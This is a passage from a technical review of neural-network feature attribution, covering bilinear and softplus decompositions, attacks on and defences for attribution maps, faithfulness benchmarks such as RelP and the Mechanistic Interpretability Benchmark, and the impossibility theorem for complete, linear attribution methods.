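The SwiGLU unit from the section on products has branches that compute x₁ + x₂ and −x₂. Without the SiLU, it returns 1 × 2 = 2 for inputs of 3 and −2. The eigenvalues of Q are 0.207 and −1.207, with eigenvectors (0.924, −0.383) and (0.383, 0.924). The first eigenvector contributes 2.591 and the second −0.591, which add up to 2. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues are the same for every input, whereas the weights in a frozen-gate decomposition change with the input. To include a bias, it is enough to add an input that always equals 1.

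The patterns are easiest to recognise in small models. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the strongest eigenvectors matched particular strokes, such as the top bar of a 5, and keeping only a few per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues also found a mechanism for negation in a small language model trained on children's stories, an example they say they picked by hand. One output feature raises the probability of positive words after "not", and it activates only when a negation and a negative-sentiment feature are both present. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

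Bilinear layers are slightly less efficient to train than SwiGLU layers. In six-layer language models trained on the same amount of text, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With equal training time, the gap shrank to 0.001. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually flattening the gate in its SiLU until it was constant. After fine-tuning on 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy with the same extra training.

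The analysis works best for a single layer. Each additional bilinear layer doubles the highest power of the input, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. Pearce and colleagues therefore analyse deeper models one layer at a time, using features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe activations with a few active units. These features depend on the data used to find them, so the analysis no longer uses only the weights. In a transformer, attention and normalisation also remain nonlinear.

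### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Some researchers change the activation function for stability instead of exactness. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that barely visible changes to an image can make its attribution map look like almost anything, including a written message. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

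‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the attribution map, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strongly the search protects the output. The search needs second derivatives, which are zero for ReLU, so they used softplus during the search and then tested the images on the original ReLU network.

They attacked six attribution methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, on VGG-16, using 100 images for each method. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its attribution map matched that of a cat photograph. The maps closely resembled their targets, no image changed class, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001.

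The researchers trace the problem to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant. If that surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. A ReLU network's surface has kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus with a parameter β, ln(1 + exp(βz))/β, rounds them off. For softplus networks whose gradient stays away from zero, they prove that

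‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ β · C · d(p, q),

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance between two points along the surface, and C depends on the weights. A smaller β therefore gives a tighter limit on manipulation.

Their defence, β-smoothing, replaces ReLU with softplus (with β around 1) when computing the explanation and keeps the original model for predictions. It largely restored the original maps of manipulated images and remained more robust when the attacker targeted it directly. It takes only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, typically takes 10 to 50. For a single neuron, the two methods are equivalent if the noise has a suitable distribution.

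β-smoothing replaces ReLU with softplus, so the explanation describes a different function. When the example neuron adds 2 and −3, ReLU's output and gradient are both 0. With β = 1, gradient times input on the softplus copy assigns 0.538 and −0.807 to the same inputs. These add up to −0.269, which is neither ReLU's output nor the 0.313 that softplus returns. Attribution graphs also explain a substitute network, but unlike β-smoothing, they include error terms that restore the original output.

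Evidence from whole networks supports this. Dombrowski and colleagues found that softplus maps match the original gradient maps well only when β is large, but the defence needs a small β. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe this mismatch as a general drawback of smoothing explanations through a surrogate model and measure it as an "explanation gap". However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that replacing ReLU with softplus, and max pooling with a smooth version, improved infidelity, a measure of how well attributions predict the effect of perturbing the input. A smoothed gradient may describe the network's behaviour over a wider area better than the exact gradient at one point does.

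Training the network with softplus from the start removes the objection, because the same function then produces both the prediction and the explanation. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) combined softplus at β = 10 with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and a penalty on curvature. They measured the correlation between attribution maps before and after adding noise to small photographs. The combination raised this correlation from 0.32 to 0.73 for the gradient and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. In networks trained with softplus and weight decay alone, accuracy was comparable to ReLU at β = 5 and 10 and slightly lower at smaller β. The noise was random, so the tests did not measure resistance to a deliberate attack.

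The ratio rule needs a function that passes through the origin, which softplus does not. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) uses a centred softplus that does, and learns β during training with a penalty on large values.

### Trained models and removed inputs

When a network is designed for exact decomposition, the decomposition is guaranteed to be exact for every input, without having to find the right rule for each module. But the guarantee applies only to networks with that design. A converted copy cannot be relied on to explain an existing model's decision, because fine-tuning may change how the model decides, as the hate-speech classifiers showed.

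Even when credits sum exactly to the output, they also don't determine how the output would change if an input were removed, as in the earlier ReLU neuron example. The table compares credits with the effects of setting one input to zero in the B-cos and bilinear examples.

| Unit | Output | Credit to 3 | Effect of removing 3 | Credit to −2 | Effect of removing −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, B = 2 | 0.139 | 0.416 | 1.139 | −0.277 | −1.361 |
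| Bilinear | 2 | 3 | 6 | −1 | 2 |

The credits in the bilinear row are gradient times input divided by 2, and the credit for the input −2 has the wrong sign. But the matrix Q contains the right answer. Multiplying out the unit gives −x₁x₂ − x₂², which is 6 − 4 for these inputs. Removing 3 deletes the 6, and removing −2 deletes both terms, so the output falls by 6 and 2 respectively. The information is lost only when the shared term of 6 is split between the two inputs.

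## Do attributions that add up identify what matters?

Credits can add up exactly to a network's output and still misrepresent what the network relies on, because completeness fixes only their total. Researchers call an attribution faithful if it matches what the network uses. They test for this by deleting inputs, randomising weights, choosing tasks with a known answer, or replacing activations inside the network.

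### Deleting inputs and randomising weights

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces the deletion test to Bach and colleagues' experiments with pixels, which others later extended to words. The test uses only the order of the attributions, so it cannot show whether their total is right. Doubling every attribution would double their total but leave the test result unchanged. In the LibraGrad experiments, leaving out the biases made the sum inexact but hardly changed the deletion score.

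Deletion also produces inputs unlike the training data. If a third of the words in a sentence are missing, the score may fall because the text is strange rather than because the network lost its evidence. Sarpong and Commey list such inputs among the common causes of failure. Some researchers retrain the network on the altered inputs to make them familiar, but the test then measures a different network from the one that made the prediction.

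Randomising the weights helped identify the sign-based rules whose maps don't depend on the class. But an attribution can pass this test even if it depends on the weights in the wrong way.

### Sentences with a known answer

In some grammar tasks, people know which word should determine the answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. Arras and colleagues collected about 29,000 sentences of real text and used a parser to find the subject of each verb. Six language models then chose between the singular and plural forms of the verb. For each sentence a model got right, the researchers attributed the difference between the two forms' scores to the earlier tokens.

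The comparison covered LRP with frozen attention, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit, a method from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023). ALTI-Logit starts from direct logit attribution. It freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors, divides each attention layer's contribution among the tokens, and traces these shares back through the earlier layers. It does not divide the feed-forward layers' contributions, so the token credits add up to the output only when an extra term is added for each feed-forward layer.

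The table shows the share of sentences in which the subject was one of the two tokens with the highest attributions. "Gradient size" ranks tokens by the length of the gradient and does not divide the output among them.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, frozen attention | AttnLRP | Gradient size | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
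| BERT-large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

Whether a method conserves total attribution does not predict how well it identifies what matters. LRP with frozen attention conserves the total apart from biases, while AttnLRP loses some of it at every softmax. Yet AttnLRP did better than LRP on BERT and Llama, but worse on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changes between models with similar parts.

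The results also depend on the choice of score. One of their scores was based on the assumption that the subject should receive positive credit and every other token zero or negative credit. On this score, gradient times input did best, at about chance level, and the three decomposition methods did worse than chance. The researchers concluded that the assumption was wrong. Even the best methods placed at most 41% of their positive credit on the subject.

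A model also may not use the evidence that grammar identifies as correct. If a model chose the verb based on a nearby adjective, a faithful attribution would highlight the adjective and lose points. Keeping only correct predictions reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a model can predict correctly from the wrong evidence.

Mistakes in a benchmark's labels can be just as serious. Arras and colleagues found that the benchmark in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* had labeled the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to another verb. That paper reported a ranking score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, but the score was 0.81 on the corrected data.

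### Predicting the effect of a patch

The result of activation patching depends on the prompt that supplies the replacement value, although researchers often treat it as a component's true effect because they measure it on the network itself. Each component also needs its own run, and patching one component at a time can miss components that back each other up, as tokens do in attention self-repair. Testing every combination of n components would take 2ⁿ runs.

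Attribution patching estimates all the individual effects at once. For each component, it computes

(patched activation − original activation) · slope of the output with respect to that activation.

This takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass. Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, needs the same number of runs and backward passes but replaces the slope with the coefficient from an LRP backward pass. In a GELU neuron, that coefficient is the frozen gate.

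The GELU neuron with inputs 3 and −2 shows when this helps. Suppose a patch replaces the 3 with a smaller number.

| New value | True change in output | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.496 | −0.542 | −0.421 |
| 2 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.841 |
| 0 | −0.887 | −3.250 | −2.524 |

The slope gives the better estimate for the smallest change. RelP is exact when the patch brings the neuron's sum to zero, because the ratio GELU(z)/z is the average slope between zero and z. Both methods greatly overestimate the largest change. RelP's estimates also do not generally add up to the change in output between two prompts, because the gates have different values on the second prompt.

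The case for RelP is clearer with normalisation. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4) and the score is the first entry after RMSNorm, which is 0.849. Replacing the stream with (5, 0), a vector of the same length, raises the score by 0.566. Freezing the divisor, as RelP does, predicts this increase exactly, while the gradient predicts 0.905. The gradient overestimates because a small step toward (5, 0) would shrink the divisor, but the full replacement leaves it unchanged.

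Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts like "When Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice". The second prompt in each pair swapped the roles of the two names. They patched the residual stream and the attention and feed-forward outputs of eight models, and measured the change in the difference between the two names' scores. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the activation patching results. "AtP" is attribution patching.

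| Model | Feed-forward, AtP | Feed-forward, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
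| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP improved every correlation for the residual stream and the feed-forward outputs. The largest gain, from 0.006 to 0.956, was for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large. For attention outputs, the change was at most 0.032 in six of the eight models, and RelP did slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, no RelP correlation exceeded 0.622.

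These results support freezing some gates, but not exact decomposition itself. The researchers froze activation gates and normalisation divisors, and used the half rule in the two model families with gated layers. They left the gradient through the attention weights unchanged, so their version of RelP does not conserve the total. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method that overestimated every effect by a factor of ten would still score 1. All the prompts came from three sentence templates for one task.

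In a second experiment, they used RelP to find which sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M make verbs agree with their subjects. They kept the highest-scoring features, replaced the others with their average values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, using a fraction of the computation. With single neurons instead of features, it did somewhat better.

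### Keeping only the best components

Patching one component at a time does not show whether a method finds a set of components that works together. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests this by keeping the components with the highest attributions and giving all the others their values from a second prompt with a different correct answer. If D is the amount by which the score of the first prompt's answer exceeds that of the second prompt's answer, keeping k components earns

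[D(k) − D(0)] / [D(all) − D(0)].

The benchmark's main score is the area under this curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A random ordering of components scores about 0.25.

Arora and colleagues compared many attribution rules on this benchmark, with attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the input as the components. They tested 12 combinations of task and model, using four models and tasks that included arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the completion task with two names. They added a second score, compactness, which is based on how often the original answer still beats the alternative and gives more weight to small sets. The table shows average validation scores.

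| Method | Does its backward rule conserve the total? | Main score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference in activation | No | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP with a conserving softmax rule | Yes | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| RelP with frozen attention | Yes | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP with ordinary attention gradients | No | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| GIM | No | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | No | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | – | 0.82 | 0.29 |
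| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | – | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | – | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Learned masks (Matryoshka Attribution) | No | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Among the LRP rules, the conserving ones did worse. The conserving softmax rule assigns credit to the attention scores in proportion to the attention weights and then divides by the scores. It may be unstable near zero, the same problem that led Achtibat and colleagues to reject similar rules. Frozen attention gives no credit to components that affect only where a head attends. This could explain why, on the two-name task in GPT-2, RelP scored 0.25 with frozen attention and 1.41 with ordinary attention gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, freezing attention raised the score on the same task from 0.41 to 1.11.

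Integrated gradients gives a cleaner comparison. As a shortcut, the benchmark's usual version for internal components multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, so its credits need not add up to the change in output. Another version, conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, so its credits add up to the change in output as the steps become small. Conductance scored 0.83, almost the same as the usual version with five steps.

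Activation patching itself scored below AttnLRP and GIM. Ranking components by the effect of inserting their values from the second prompt gives an average of 1.15 across the individual results. The opposite test, which restores one original value at a time in a run on the second prompt, gives 0.28, hardly better than a random order. So RelP can match activation patching closely and still choose poor sets of components.

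The learned masks led on the benchmark's main score. Matryoshka Attribution gives each component an adjustable score. At each training step, it draws a random number k, keeps mainly the k components with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, and their sum has no meaning. When the components were connections between parts of the model, the method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

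These margins overstate the method's advantage because it trains on nearly the same objective the benchmark measures. The main score also has no upper limit. Removing components that favour the other answer can push the score difference far above the full model's, so a high score may not mean a faithful copy of the model's behaviour. On compactness, learned masks barely beat integrated gradients with ten steps. For connections on the validation tasks, they scored 0.83, worse than the 0.93 for integrated gradients with five steps.

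### The impossibility theorem

Completeness can also hide the information a user wants. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers how a model responds when one input changes near its current value. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would improve the chance of approval, or a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

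The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. With several baseline inputs, completeness means that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baselines. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of functions of one input each, each input has the same attribution as it would for its own function alone.

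There are also two assumptions about the setting. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user asks about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as the class of ReLU networks is.

Two models with a single input are enough to show the problem. Each consists of straight lines between the values in the table.

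| Input | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Output of model B | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, completeness requires an attribution of 3 − 1 = 2 for both models, because each outputs 3 at the input and 1 at the baseline. But raising the input slightly raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Attributions can also differ when behavior near the input is the same. If A returned 5 at the baseline, the attribution would be −2, even though the model would behave exactly as before near 3. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because the class includes models that depend on only one of them.

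Now suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls. The rule sees the same number for A and B, so if it answers "rises" with probability q for one model, it does so for the other. It is then right with probability q for A and 1 − q for B. In general, the theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's lowest success rates on the two groups of models it has to tell apart. Guessing with a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

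The gradient does not have this weakness for small changes, because it is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition for ReLU networks preserves the gradient information, and its terms still add up exactly to the output. It gives the input 3 in model A and −3 in model B, with bias terms of 0 and 6. Dividing the input's term by the input's value gives the slope. The problem in the theorem therefore comes from requiring the inputs alone to account for the whole difference in output from a distant baseline.

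A worst-case limit does not establish how often such failures occur. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, attributions from complete and linear methods can have the opposite sign to the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets, choosing 20 examples per dataset and varying one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower an input and whether the input mattered. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data. No method clearly beat guessing on images, so the gradient's guarantee for very small changes helped little there.

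### Replies to the theorem

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising, on the grounds that a simple summary cannot capture a highly nonlinear model. It proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions, with only one group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving credit to groups of inputs instead. But the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not require complicated models either, since models A and B have only one bend each.

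Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the theorem limits how much a user can infer from their results. Sarpong and Commey go too far when they summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. For models A and B, checking the outputs at 2.5 and 3.5 is enough. Arora and colleagues argue that their learned masks follow this advice, because the user chooses the objective. They also argue that the theorem does not apply to the masks, because the scores are neither complete nor linear. But avoiding the theorem does not guarantee that the scores can be used to answer questions other than the one they were trained on.

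Complete attributions can still be informative when the question is about a change all the way to the baseline. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a module to edit a language model's residual stream so that the model would respond as if its prompt had been different. They used integrated gradients to divide the effect among the edits at each token, with no edits as the baseline, and then removed edits one at a time. The median rank correlation between attribution and measured effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Using only the size of each edit in place of its attribution, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.53.

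Removing an edit returns it to its baseline value, so the theorem's assumption about the baseline does not hold here. The correlations may overstate the method's accuracy, though. Each covers only ten edits. The researchers chose five for their large attributions and five at random, and a wide gap between the two groups makes the order easier to predict.
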